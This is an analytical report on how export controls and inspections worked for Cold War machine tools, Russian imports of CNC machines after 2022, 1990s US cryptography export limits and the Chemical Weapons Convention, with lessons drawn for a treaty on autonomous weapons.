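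Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of more than $100 million, and barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. Police arrested two Toshiba Machine employees. The company's president resigned, as did the parent group's chairman and president, although Wrubel found no evidence that the parent had known of the sale. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager with giving false information. Members of the US Congress smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and Congress included sanctions in the 1988 trade act. The Reagan administration had opposed the sanctions for fear of weakening CoCom. Japan and Norway both enlarged their licensing staffs.

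### What the propeller machines changed

American officials described the damage as enormous. One at the Pentagon estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion to catch up. Senator Jesse Helms told the Senate that NATO could once hear Soviet submarines from 200 miles away but could now hear them from only ten. Other estimates of the cost, according to King's College London, ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, a spread wide enough to suggest that nobody had measured it.

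The dates also weaken the largest claims. The Victor III submarines, which the Soviet navy introduced in the late 1970s, were already much quieter than earlier classes. Soviet yards had also started building the first submarines of two newer classes, known in the West as Mike and Sierra, before Toshiba Machine signed its contracts. Wrubel accepts that the sale did serious harm but notes that the Soviet Union had made advances of its own. Propellers are only one source of a submarine's noise. The pumps and turbines inside the hull also make noise, which designers reduce mainly by changing how they mount the machinery.

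American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines had cut the submarine propellers, but later decided that the five-axis machines had, and that the larger nine-axis machines were for aircraft carriers. The sale probably helped the Soviet navy make better propellers, perhaps sooner. But it did not start the move to quieter submarines, and no published estimate of how much it contributed looks reliable.

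### Five-axis machines in 2009

CoCom closed in 1994, but controls on machine tools continued under the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a similar body for nuclear-related goods. Members still issued their own licences. By 2009, when Watts and colleagues examined American controls, a buyer whom the United States refused could often get the tools elsewhere without false papers.

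They tested for foreign availability, the extent to which a controlled buyer can get an equivalent product from a supplier outside the controls. They found 45 companies making five-axis milling machines and machining centres in places to which American companies needed a licence to export them. Taiwan had 22 of these companies, China 20, and Brazil, India and Russia one each. Chinese firms had acquired some of their expertise by buying foreign manufacturers or forming joint ventures with them. In 2005, for example, Dalian Machine Tool bought 70% of Zimmermann, a German maker of large five-axis machines.

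American companies were already minor suppliers. Germany and Japan accounted for about half of world exports in the relevant customs categories in 2007, and the United States for 4%, although those categories also include many simpler machines. Washington refused only three of 217 licence applications between 2001 and 2007. But an American exporter waited an average of three and a half months for a licence to sell to China, while a Swiss exporter waited two to four weeks. American manufacturers estimated that export controls had cost them $95.8 million in sales between 2005 and 2008, mostly to China and Russia, and that the orders had often gone to German or French firms. But these manufacturers wanted looser rules, and one of them accounted for $65 million of the total.

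Watts and colleagues concluded that foreign supply had made the American control on certain machines ineffective, but they did not find enough evidence of foreign availability for five-axis grinding machines, which finish parts for missile guidance and sensors. American rules covered any milling machine with five coordinated axes, regardless of accuracy. Among machines with less than two metres of travel, the Chinese models with published figures on the main international standard were accurate to between 8 and 12 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), while the best American ones reached 3. Only five of the 20 Chinese companies published usable figures for machines of this size. Watts and colleagues recommended controlling machines by accuracy as well as by number of axes, which would have lifted the licence requirement for less accurate machines and kept it for the most accurate.

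Washington also had less control over supply than its rules implied. In two cases, Japanese companies or the Japanese government refused to sell five-axis machines to American customers, one of them a government body, because the machines were for nuclear work.

### Russia's imports since 2022

Russia had little machine tool industry of its own when it entered the full-scale war in Ukraine. In the mid-2010s it imported as much as 90% of its machine tools, according to *War Machine* (2024), a study by C4ADS, an American research group that traces illicit trade. Western governments and Japan restricted sales to Russia in 2022 and added machine tools to their common list of high-priority goods in February 2024, S&P Global reports.

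Russia kept buying machine tools, acquiring more than 22,000 computer-controlled machines, along with parts and consumables, for $18.2 billion from the start of 2023 to July 2024, according to a customs study by the Economic Security Council of Ukraine that United24 Media summarised. But the same summary gives China 62% of imports, worth $2.6 billion, which implies a total of only about $4.2 billion. That is about $190,000 a machine, a believable price, so most of the $18.2 billion was probably for other things. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Chinese cos. become leading supplier of CNC machinery for Russian defence sector* puts China's share at 80–90%, citing the same Ukrainian organisation. China is the largest supplier by both estimates, but its exact share is uncertain.

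At least 190 of the 210 Russian importers that the Ukrainian organisation analysed had worked with defence enterprises, its senior adviser said, according to the Kyiv Post.

Western and Japanese machines continued to reach Russia through third countries, chiefly China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In one chain that C4ADS traced, an Emirati company, Amegino, directed a Chinese firm to ship machines made by Japan's Tsugami to a distributor in Moscow. In another, a Hong Kong company sent South Korean machines to Russia, some through used-equipment dealers. Russian subsidiaries of foreign manufacturers also kept importing their parent companies' products after the parents said they were leaving. VSquare (2026) reported that machine tools from a factory in Pleszew, Poland, were still reaching Russia. Its journalists approached a Turkish intermediary to see whether they could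 send one there, and found the sanctions easy to evade.

Tighter enforcement in 2024 had some effect on industrial goods in general. Russia's imports of industrial equipment fell from more than $11 billion in 2023 to $7.7 billion, according to customs data in The Insider's *Tightening loopholes*. Metalworking machines were the exception. Imports of Western and Japanese ones rose, and Tsugami was the leading brand arriving through China. However, United24 Media reported that German machines, once 15–20% of the Russian market, had nearly disappeared and that Japanese and South Korean ones had declined similarly. The two accounts may differ because some data record the country that shipped a machine and others record its brand. Comprehensive Russian customs data are not available beyond 2023, so researchers such as those at the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE 2026) have to reconstruct later trade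 from other countries' reported exports.

### What the controls cost Russia and what they missed

Russia lost most of its direct trade with the best manufacturers, so it now pays brokers, waits for roundabout deliveries and relies heavily on one country. The brokers profit from this trade. Promoil, a Russian distributor that lists the tank maker Uralvagonzavod and the Kalashnikov group among its partners, increased its net income sixfold in 2023, the year the United States sanctioned it. StateWatch, a Ukrainian research group, considers the common list and two later rounds of EU sanctions a significant setback for Russia's arms industry.

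But the controls did not stop Russian factories from equipping themselves to make missiles and shells. The Insider suggests that imports fell in 2024 partly because many plants had finished modernising by 2023, in which case some of the controls' apparent success came after the machines had arrived. An embargo also could not affect equipment already in place, such as the rows of Japanese Okuma machines shown in a 2017 photograph of the Kalashnikov plant.

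Controllers are the machine-tool component for which Russia still depends most on a few foreign companies. Ukrainian military intelligence says that the Chinese machines Russia buys contain controllers from Siemens and Heidenhain of Germany and Fanuc of Japan. According to RBC-Ukraine, the agency says this is because Russian engineers know these systems and have written most of their part programs for them. Chinese manufacturers can buy the controllers legally, build them into their own machines and sell the result as a Chinese product.

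StateWatch's *Chinese Wrapping, Western Filling* followed this route in June 2026. Promoil was selling machines under two brands, Solex and Stanza, that hardly exist outside Russia. In a customer's promotional video, sheets of paper covered the original makers' logos. The investigators compared models and identified the manufacturers as Neway and Taikan of China and Akira Seiki of Taiwan. Nearly all the machines in Promoil's catalogue had Siemens or Fanuc controllers. Siemens replied that it had supplied no sanctioned goods to Russia but could not always rule out that some arrived without its knowledge. Fanuc said it required its customers to commit in writing not to supply Russia.

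StateWatch regards the controller companies as the only remaining point of leverage. In theory they are a chokepoint, meaning that so few companies control this stage of supply that they can deny it to others. But if Siemens and Fanuc refused to supply Chinese machine builders, they would lose one of their largest markets and encourage those builders to use domestic controllers, which at least four Chinese companies were already making for five-axis machines in 2009. Russia seems to depend on Siemens and Fanuc controllers as much because its engineers are trained on them and have existing programs for them as because it lacks alternatives, so a cut-off would probably disrupt production only temporarily.

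### Machines that stop when someone moves them

Some manufacturers try to keep control of a machine after selling it. In December 2007, the Japanese company Mazak announced that it was fitting relocation detectors to all its new machines (American Machinist, *Yamazaki initiative supports social responsibility and export compliance*, 2007). If the owner moves the machine, it will not run again until Mazak supplies a code. Vernyi welcomed the idea in *Mazak Makes a Stand on Export Control Compliance*, though Mazak's American president admitted that some buyers might worry about resale value. Other Japanese makers, including Okuma and Mori Seiki, fitted similar devices. Later proposals for location checks on AI chips use a similar principle.

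Manufacturers have usually decided for themselves whether to fit detectors. Watts and colleagues recommended only that the US government encourage such devices. In March 2014 Japan's trade ministry, by then renamed METI, went further and began to require detectors on controlled machines that manufacturers send to dealers' stock before there is a final buyer. The rule applied to one group of destinations, which included China, India and much of South-East Asia. METI acted because buyers kept breaking their written assurances. In a 2015 petition, *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて*, the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC asked for an exemption for seven places, including Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam. It argued that the detector made small lathes uncompetitive and that METI should punish only the dealers who broke the rules.

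Japan also rewards manufacturers for fitting detectors. Under changes set out in METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正* (May 2025), exporters can send machines with detectors to some countries under a bulk licence, without applying separately for each sale.

The evidence that the detectors work comes mainly from the industry. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association and CISTEC told METI in *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021) that a machine cannot cut once its detector has tripped, so moving it creates no security risk. They wanted METI to stop treating such cases as breaches if the exporter sent photographs of the locked machine. The request suggests that detectors do trip on machines that owners have moved without permission. However, it comes from companies asking for lighter rules, and it doesn't report how many diverted machines stayed locked or the results of any attempt to bypass the lock. Anyone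 who holds the codes can also defeat the device without technical skill, such as a dealer's technician who is willing to restart a machine in the wrong country.

Buyers of Japanese machines often sign a letter promising to use them only for civilian purposes and not to resell them without consent. The detector is a small device for verifying the promise on resale, but it cannot verify civilian use, because a machine can cut missile parts without leaving the factory where the seller installed it. Some manufacturers can use their online maintenance connection to check what a customer is making. The same connection could expose secret designs, and Watts and colleagues found that most American government users kept their machines offline for that reason.

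### Why control worked in part

In the early 1980s, few companies could make nine-axis propeller machines, so the Soviet Union arranged a fraud across two countries to get them. Export controls weakened as China and Taiwan learned to make good five-axis machines, and they remain strongest for the most accurate machines and for the controllers. The machines had civilian uses throughout, so the number of suppliers mattered more than those uses did.

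The size of machine tools and the records they leave helped export controls less than one might expect. A 220-tonne machine needs a ship, foundations and foreign fitters, and even a small lathe has a serial number and a customs record. Investigators have used such records to work out which machines reached Russia and by what route, but usually after delivery. Licensing officers still depend heavily on the exporter's own description of the goods. Japanese police raided the manufacturer Horkos in 2008 on suspicion that it had understated its machines' capabilities to avoid licensing, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Japnese Bust Export Violator* (2008). Japan's trade ministry, METI, tightened the rules in 2025 for exporters who did not make the machine themselves. If the machine is less than 20 years old and they rely on their own measurements to show that it needs no licence, they must now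 check the figures with the manufacturer and notify the ministry.

Suppliers keep some power after a sale because machine tools need parts and service. Kongsberg had signed a five-year service agreement for its controllers in Leningrad. When the scandal broke in 1987, Norway ended that support and Japan forbade Toshiba Machine to deliver spare parts, but the first machines had already been running for more than three years. Withdrawing service does not stop a factory at once, and Russian distributors now import spare parts through the same brokers they use for the machines.

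## Cryptography: export limits on software that anyone could copy

Customs officers can find a machine tool, but a disk of encryption software looks like any other disk. By the 1990s, anyone with a telephone line could also send the software abroad without a disk. The United States restricted its export anyway, and the restrictions had more effect than one might expect.

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key, so that only someone with the key can read it. Computers store the key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. If the scrambling method has no flaw, an eavesdropper must try keys one by one, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 65,536 times as many. Using the longer key takes almost no additional computation.

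### From government monopoly to open research

After the Second World War, governments bought nearly all encryption equipment. This changed in the 1970s, as Diffie and Landau recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit method developed at IBM, for its sensitive but unclassified information. At about the same time, academics invented public-key cryptography. Until then, two people needed to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, and often sent it by courier. In 1975 and 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman worked out how two strangers could agree on a key over a tapped line. Van Oorschot tells this history in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*.

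The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, tried to slow this research. One of its employees unofficially warned an engineering society that a talk by Stanford researchers, including Hellman, could break export law. Stanford's lawyers reviewed the issue and the talk went ahead, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA also hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers could choose to send the agency their papers for comment.

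The government had more success controlling sales. It never seriously asked Congress to regulate encryption inside the United States, but export rules also affected the products sold there, because most companies preferred to make one exportable product rather than two versions. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad.

### Munitions rules and the 40-bit limit

American law classed encryption as a munition. An exporter needed a State Department licence for each sale and had to name the final customer, which was awkward for companies that sold through dealers. The department could refuse a sale even if the buyer could easily get an equivalent product from another country. For dual-use goods, which the Commerce Department licensed, officials had to consider whether equivalents were available abroad.

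Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, as one might separate hunting rifles from artillery by calibre. Diffie and Landau object that encryption good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. Officials partly conceded this in the rules, which let banks use encryption of any strength for money transactions.

In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on quick export approval for mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. The public keys that protected those keys in transit could be up to 512 bits. Public keys have to be longer because an attacker can break them with far less work than trying every key. An attacker can break an RSA key, for example, by splitting a large number into its prime factors. The National Research Council could find no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought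 it was probably a political compromise.

To check that a program used an approved encryption method, the State Department sent the company some test data and a key. The company encrypted the data with its product and sent back the result, and the product passed if the result was correct. This is one of the few steps in the history of export control that resembles software verification, and it did not require the company to hand over its source code. But a correct result showed only that the product could encrypt in the approved way, and could not rule out a second, stronger method hidden elsewhere in the program.

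The government also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption if they had a "socket" where a user could add it. One large American software company sold its main product in modules and found no sensible way to export a version that accepted encryption modules, so its American customers also got weaker encryption than they would otherwise have had. The Geneva definition of autonomous weapons, which also depends on capability, is broad in the same way as the socket rule.

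### How quickly the keys fell

Researchers and hobbyists soon showed in public how little protection the permitted keys gave.

| Date | Key | Equipment | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One $83,000 graphics computer at MIT | 8 days |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | Thousands of volunteers' computers, linked by the internet | About 3 months |
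| July 1998 | 56 bits | A purpose-built machine that cost less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | The same machine and about 100,000 volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

The MIT student's computer tried about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try all the 40-bit keys. At that speed, trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,750 years. The 1998 machine, built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, tried roughly 90 billion keys a second and could have tried all the 40-bit keys in about 12 seconds.

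A limit on key length therefore went out of date quickly, and companies could not sell products that hobbyists had broken in public. In September 1998, two months after the machine's first success, the government made 56-bit products easier to export. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, and the machine would have needed about a hundred billion billion years to try them all.

### Clipper and the move to the Commerce Department

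The government also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping a way to read it. In 1993 it proposed replacing DES with an 80-bit method built into the Clipper chip. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, and release it to investigators who had legal authority. The government adopted the standard in 1994, but few people bought the product. Foreign customers had little reason to want encryption that the US government could read.

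In 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Many of the same officials moved with it, so exporters expected little to change. For 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for much the same idea as Clipper.

Diffie and Landau think the public argument for these schemes weakened the coalition behind them. The NSA's main targets were foreign governments, some of them friendly, which was awkward to say in public. Officials talked instead about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Their proposals then moved towards what the police needed, which was access to one suspect's messages under a court order. This was of little use to the NSA, which wanted to search large volumes of foreign traffic unnoticed, and the intelligence agencies lost enthusiasm.

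### Source code in print and in court

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free email encryption program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not try to stop the book, presumably because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the freedom to publish.

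The rules that followed let anyone mail a printed program abroad but required a licence to send the same program on a floppy disk or post it on a website. The government reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the system in court. He had written Snuffle, an encryption program less than four printed pages long, partly to expose an oddity in the rules. The government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense any input into a short code that nobody can work back from. Snuffle turned any such function into an encryption system. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his code, his instructions in English and even his academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

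In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three appeal judges ruled for Bernstein. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can control a machine directly. The majority replied that cryptographers write source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians write equations. It therefore held that officials could not require a licence before publication under rules that gave them almost unlimited discretion and allowed no appeal to a court. The judges did not decide whether the same protection covered object code, the form that a computer runs.

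The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government then issued new regulations and the rehearing never took place. No higher court settled whether the United States may require a license to publish source code, a question that has come up again with AI models.

### Why the government gave way

The National Research Council's report, which Congress had requested, was an early setback for the controls. The committee concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks and that DES products should be easy to export. In the committee's view, export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge". Many critics of government policy had expected the committee to side with the administration, and 13 of its 16 experts had security clearances.

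Foreign companies were meanwhile filling the gap. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reported 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in a survey 18 months earlier. At least 167 used methods stronger than DES. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products about as good as American ones on average. An industry group that campaigned against the controls paid for part of the survey, and a count of products does not show how many people used them. The National Research Council looked through foreign brochures in 1996 and found serious weaknesses, such as a British product that accepted a one-character key, but it did not think American products were any better.

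The German company Brokat was probably better evidence for the industry's case than the totals. It started in 1994 and offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in browsers from Netscape or Microsoft. By 1998 it had half the European market for internet banking software, although encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. American companies were therefore losing sales of whole systems because of one restricted component. The Irish-British company Baltimore Technologies sold a program that added 128-bit encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers, so there was little point in limiting those browsers.

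Open-source software was even harder to control, because no single manufacturer was responsible for it. Programmers could take an American operating system without encryption and add their own abroad. The US military also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, and companies were unlikely to build strong encryption into products they could not export.

Electronic commerce brought these pressures into Congress. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1999, a sponsor of one bill said the bill would free American exports wherever foreign products were equally strong. A more liberal bill passed five House committees. Before it reached the floor, Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support, announced on 16 September that the government would relax the rules itself, which let the administration avoid a law that would have limited its discretion.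 The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. In June the European Union dropped most controls on encryption exports among its members and close partners, and the United States followed in July.

Under the rules of January 2000, the United States looked mostly at who was buying encryption, instead of trying to tell civilian from military products by their technical properties, mainly key length. Companies could sell retail products almost freely after a single government review, but sales to foreign governments and products for large communications networks still faced restrictions.

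### What the controls delayed

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls and worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain if the controls were lifted. They nonetheless conclude that the policy succeeded for 40 of its 50 years. For most of that time, the policy faced few obstacles because few civilians wanted encryption and American companies dominated computing.

The export limits of the 1990s are a harder test. Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that they expected encryption to spread eventually and wanted to delay that. Delay was useful because interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. An encrypted message stands out when most others are readable, but if millions of people encrypt by default, even with weak keys, the equipment can no longer select messages by their content.

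The controls worked mainly through those defaults. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in North America, but the version it offered for download worldwide had only export-strength encryption. Downloading was easier, so even in the United States more people used the weak version. Microsoft shipped one version of Windows NT worldwide with 40-bit encryption. American customers could replace the encryption module, but many were unlikely to. Strong free programs such as PGP were available throughout, but most people use whatever comes with the product they already have.

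It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused. The National Research Council committee thought that both the controls and a lack of interest mattered. It noted that Americans rarely used encryption either, though they could legally use any they liked. But the controls had also weakened the products Americans bought, so their low use cannot be put down to lack of interest alone.

The controls were much less effective against the NSA's most important targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used systems that were unbreakable in practice.

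### Weak ciphers in 2015

Netscape developed SSL, the system for encrypting web traffic, while the controls were in force, and gave it weak "export" settings as well as strong ones. The blog post *Attack of the week* (2015) describes the protocol as "deliberately designed to be broken". SSL's successor, TLS, kept the export settings until its designers dropped them from a later version of the standard, but much of the software in use still supported them to work with old equipment.

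In 2015 *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues) described FREAK, an attack that exploited these settings. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for example on a public wireless network. When the browser asks for strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to ask for the export setting. A site that still supports that setting replies with a 512-bit RSA key. A correctly written browser would reject this key because it had not asked for one, but many browsers had a bug that made them accept it. The attacker then factors the key, which by 2015 cost about $100 in rented computing, and can read and alter the traffic. At the end of the TLS handshake, both sides compare their records of the messages exchanged, but an attacker who has broken the key can forge this check too.

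The Logjam attack, published two months later, used the export setting for Diffie and Hellman's method. Many servers relied on the same large prime number, and most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on that number. An attacker could do this work once and then break individual connections quickly.

About 10% of popular websites were vulnerable to FREAK and 8% to Logjam, according to the lecture slides *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. These figures don't measure how often data was stolen. Alex Halderman, one of Logjam's discoverers, blamed the 1990s export restrictions and said that "today that backdoor is wide open". The restrictions explain why the weak settings existed, but the United States had relaxed them 15 years earlier, and software companies could have removed the settings at any time since.

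### Intrusion software and today's rules

In December 2013, after companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to extend export controls to products that create, deliver or operate "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences to take data or change how it runs. The controls also covered the technical knowledge for developing intrusion software, but not the software itself.

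Security researchers share much of that knowledge in order to fix flaws. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules in 2015, researchers and companies objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a dangerous bug. The United States did not adopt the proposal and took the issue back to the other members. In December 2017 the members exempted sharing this knowledge to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyber attacks, and American rules based on the revised text took effect in 2022. The exemption depends on why someone is sharing a description of a flaw, because an attacker and a defender may need the same description.

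Encryption also remains on the Wassenaar list and on national lists, although most consumer products no longer need individual licences. According to the Commerce Department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, the United States still required a review before sale, reports after export, and licences for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern" after 2000. It has since cut back the reviews and reports. Since 2021, programmers who publish source code that uses standard encryption methods have not had to notify the government. Some specialised products still need a licence if the buyer is a foreign government.

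### From software to weapons

The encryption controls slowed ordinary users, who accepted whatever encryption their browser came with, but did little to stop governments that could write their own software. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be aimed mainly at governments. If the United States and its allies restricted exports of targeting software, they might delay a militia or a small army that buys finished drones, but probably not a major military power with its own programmers.

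None of this tested the verification of a treaty, because the controls did not rest on an agreement between states to limit their own encryption. Foreign buyers of products licensed as munitions had to accept limits on use and resale in their contracts. The United States could punish a breach, for example by refusing the buyer further exports, but the National Research Council found that such enforcement could be cumbersome, uncertain and slow. Companies took the State Department's encryption test because they wanted permission to export, and they had little reason to cheat when a stronger product could lead to a criminal investigation. A state hiding a banned weapon would have a much stronger reason to write a program that passed a test and then behaved differently.

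Weapons also need hardware. Anyone who copies an encryption program can run it on an ordinary computer, but a copied targeting program cannot attack anything without a drone, a camera and an explosive charge. An army that wants 100,000 armed drones needs factories and depots for them. The National Research Council made a similar distinction within cryptography. It thought that governments could control encryption hardware roughly as they controlled traditional munitions, but that people could copy software endlessly at almost no cost.

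Inspecting the hardware does little to verify a ban that covers only autonomous drones, because an army could store the banned software elsewhere and install it in an afternoon. It could remove the software just as easily before an inspection. Leaving the software installed but switched off would offer little assurance either, since the FREAK attackers needed to change only one message to make a website use a setting its owners had probably forgotten.

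## Chemicals: inspecting a civilian industry

Chemical companies let foreign inspectors into their factories because their governments have joined a treaty, not to get an export licence as the software companies did. The same industry supplied the first modern chemical weapons. Before the First World War, German firms dominated the synthetic dye market, and they used poisonous gases such as chlorine and phosgene as ingredients. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it over the Allied trenches. When the army introduced mustard gas in 1917, the dye maker BASF produced the main ingredient, thiodiglycol, from a chemical it already made for indigo.

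Civilian industry still uses chemicals and equipment that could also serve for chemical weapons. Manufacturers use phosgene to make plastics and foam, and thiodiglycol goes into inks and textile dyes. Gerhard Schrader, a German chemist, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, in 1936 while looking for insecticides. A factory that makes pesticides or drug ingredients in batches has corrosion-resistant reactors, filters and waste treatment that could also be used to make a nerve agent. Such factories may change products several times a year, so inspectors cannot tell from the pipework alone what a factory made last month.

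### A ban on a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remained outside the treaty in September 2025, according to the OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). By July 2023, member states had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes.

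The treaty counts any toxic chemical, and its ingredients, as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons, according to the text reproduced by India's treaty authority, NACWC. A waterworks can therefore keep chlorine, but an army may not put it in a bomb. Because the definition doesn't depend on a list of substances, the ban also covers poisons invented after it was written. The condition on quantity gives inspectors something to check, because a laboratory can justify a gram of sarin for antidote research but not five tonnes.

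The treaty does have lists, called schedules, but they determine what states must declare and where inspectors go, not what is illegal.

| Category | Examples | A site must declare above (per year) | Routine inspections above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: almost no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost any production, with a ceiling of one tonne held per country | Any declared production facility |
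| Schedule 2: limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large civilian use | Phosgene, chloropicrin | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Solvents, pesticides, drug ingredients | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The last row covers plants that make no listed chemicals but could switch to making them. Chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine have a lower threshold because these elements are found in nerve agents and mustard gas.

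### One factory, from declaration to report

Suppose a factory in England uses 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink, well above the 10 tonnes at which a site becomes liable to inspection. Within 90 days of the end of each year, the British government has to tell the OPCW where the factory is, how much thiodiglycol it bought and used, and for what. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, available on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, also requires a forecast for the following year.

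*Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK government's guide for British firms, describes the rest of the procedure. The OPCW selects sites with an algorithm based on the risk a site poses and the time since its last inspection. British sites with Schedule 2 chemicals can expect inspectors every three or four years, with at least 48 hours' notice.

Two to four inspectors land at an airport, where British officials check their passports and compare their sealed equipment with an approved list. At the factory, managers brief them for up to three hours, because the inspectors know little about the place. They walk through the ink plant, the control room, the warehouse, the waste treatment works and any disused buildings. They also look at the filters in the laboratories and the medicines in the first-aid room, probably because people making a nerve agent would need much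 better ventilation than people making ink, as well as antidotes.

Next the inspectors spend hours with invoices, stock counts and production records to work out a material balance, which compares what came in with what went out. Say the factory started the year with 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol, bought 41, recorded 1 as waste and ended with 5. It should have used 41 tonnes. If it declared using only 40, a tonne is missing, and the inspectors will ask whether the cause was a bad meter, a spill, a clerical error or a diversion. Even with honest records, a measurement error of 1% on 40 tonnes is 400 kilograms, so the balance is better at exposing a large diversion than a small one.

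Inspectors occasionally test samples for listed chemicals that should not be there. Factory staff take the samples while the inspectors watch.

The visit may last up to 96 hours, or 24 at a plant that makes only Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals. Within another 24 hours, the inspectors write a preliminary report, and the company can correct mistakes and object to including business secrets. British officials then check that the inspectors have erased their computer drives. The final report usually follows within two weeks. Small discrepancies, such as an outdated owner's name, are common. If inspectors find an undeclared plant or seriously wrong quantities, the government has to correct its declaration. If they can't reach a conclusion because of missing records or locked doors, they can record an "uncertainty". This is very rare and signals to every other member that the country may be in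 breach.

By May 2013, states had declared 5,382 industrial sites, according to IDSA (2013), an Indian defence research institute. The OPCW (2025) received declarations of relevant facilities or activities from 88 states for 2023. Britain's share has shrunk with its chemical industry. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that 66 British organisations declared large-scale production of unlisted organic chemicals in 2025, down from 153 in 1998, and that nine declared Schedule 2 chemicals. Inspectors visited three British industrial sites in 2025.

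The OPCW inspected 200 industrial sites worldwide in 2024 (OPCW, 2025). Of these, 137 made unlisted organic chemicals, and those inspections took about eight inspector-days on average, compared with 18 at Schedule 2 sites. At 200 inspections a year, visiting 5,000 sites once would take about 25 years, although many declared sites are too small to qualify for inspection. OPCW members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). India objected to the lower figure, and Britain also wanted to return to 241, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). Verification is inexpensive, at about €33 million in the 2026 budget.

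### Managed access and challenge inspections

A factory can protect its secrets through managed access, limiting what inspectors see without stopping them from checking compliance. The British guide suggests covering equipment unrelated to the inspection, logging off computers and clearing papers from desks. If a site has many similar buildings or filing cabinets, the inspectors may choose a few at random to examine. The company still has to demonstrate compliance by other means, and the guide warns that routinely covering things up will arouse suspicion.

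Sampling equipment can also limit what inspectors learn. OPCW inspectors can run their chemical analyser in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. This lets them check the ink factory for mustard gas without learning the ink's formula.

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If one member suspects another of hiding something, it can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in that country with 12 hours' notice. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority (31 of its 41 members). The host can use managed access here too, and it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them inside the suspect site.

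The United States proposed giving inspectors much freer access in 1984, but backed away in 1991 because it was concerned about its own secret sites. British officials had held practice challenge inspections at military bases, some highly sensitive, and found that hosts could usually satisfy inspectors without showing them everything. These exercises shaped the managed access rules.

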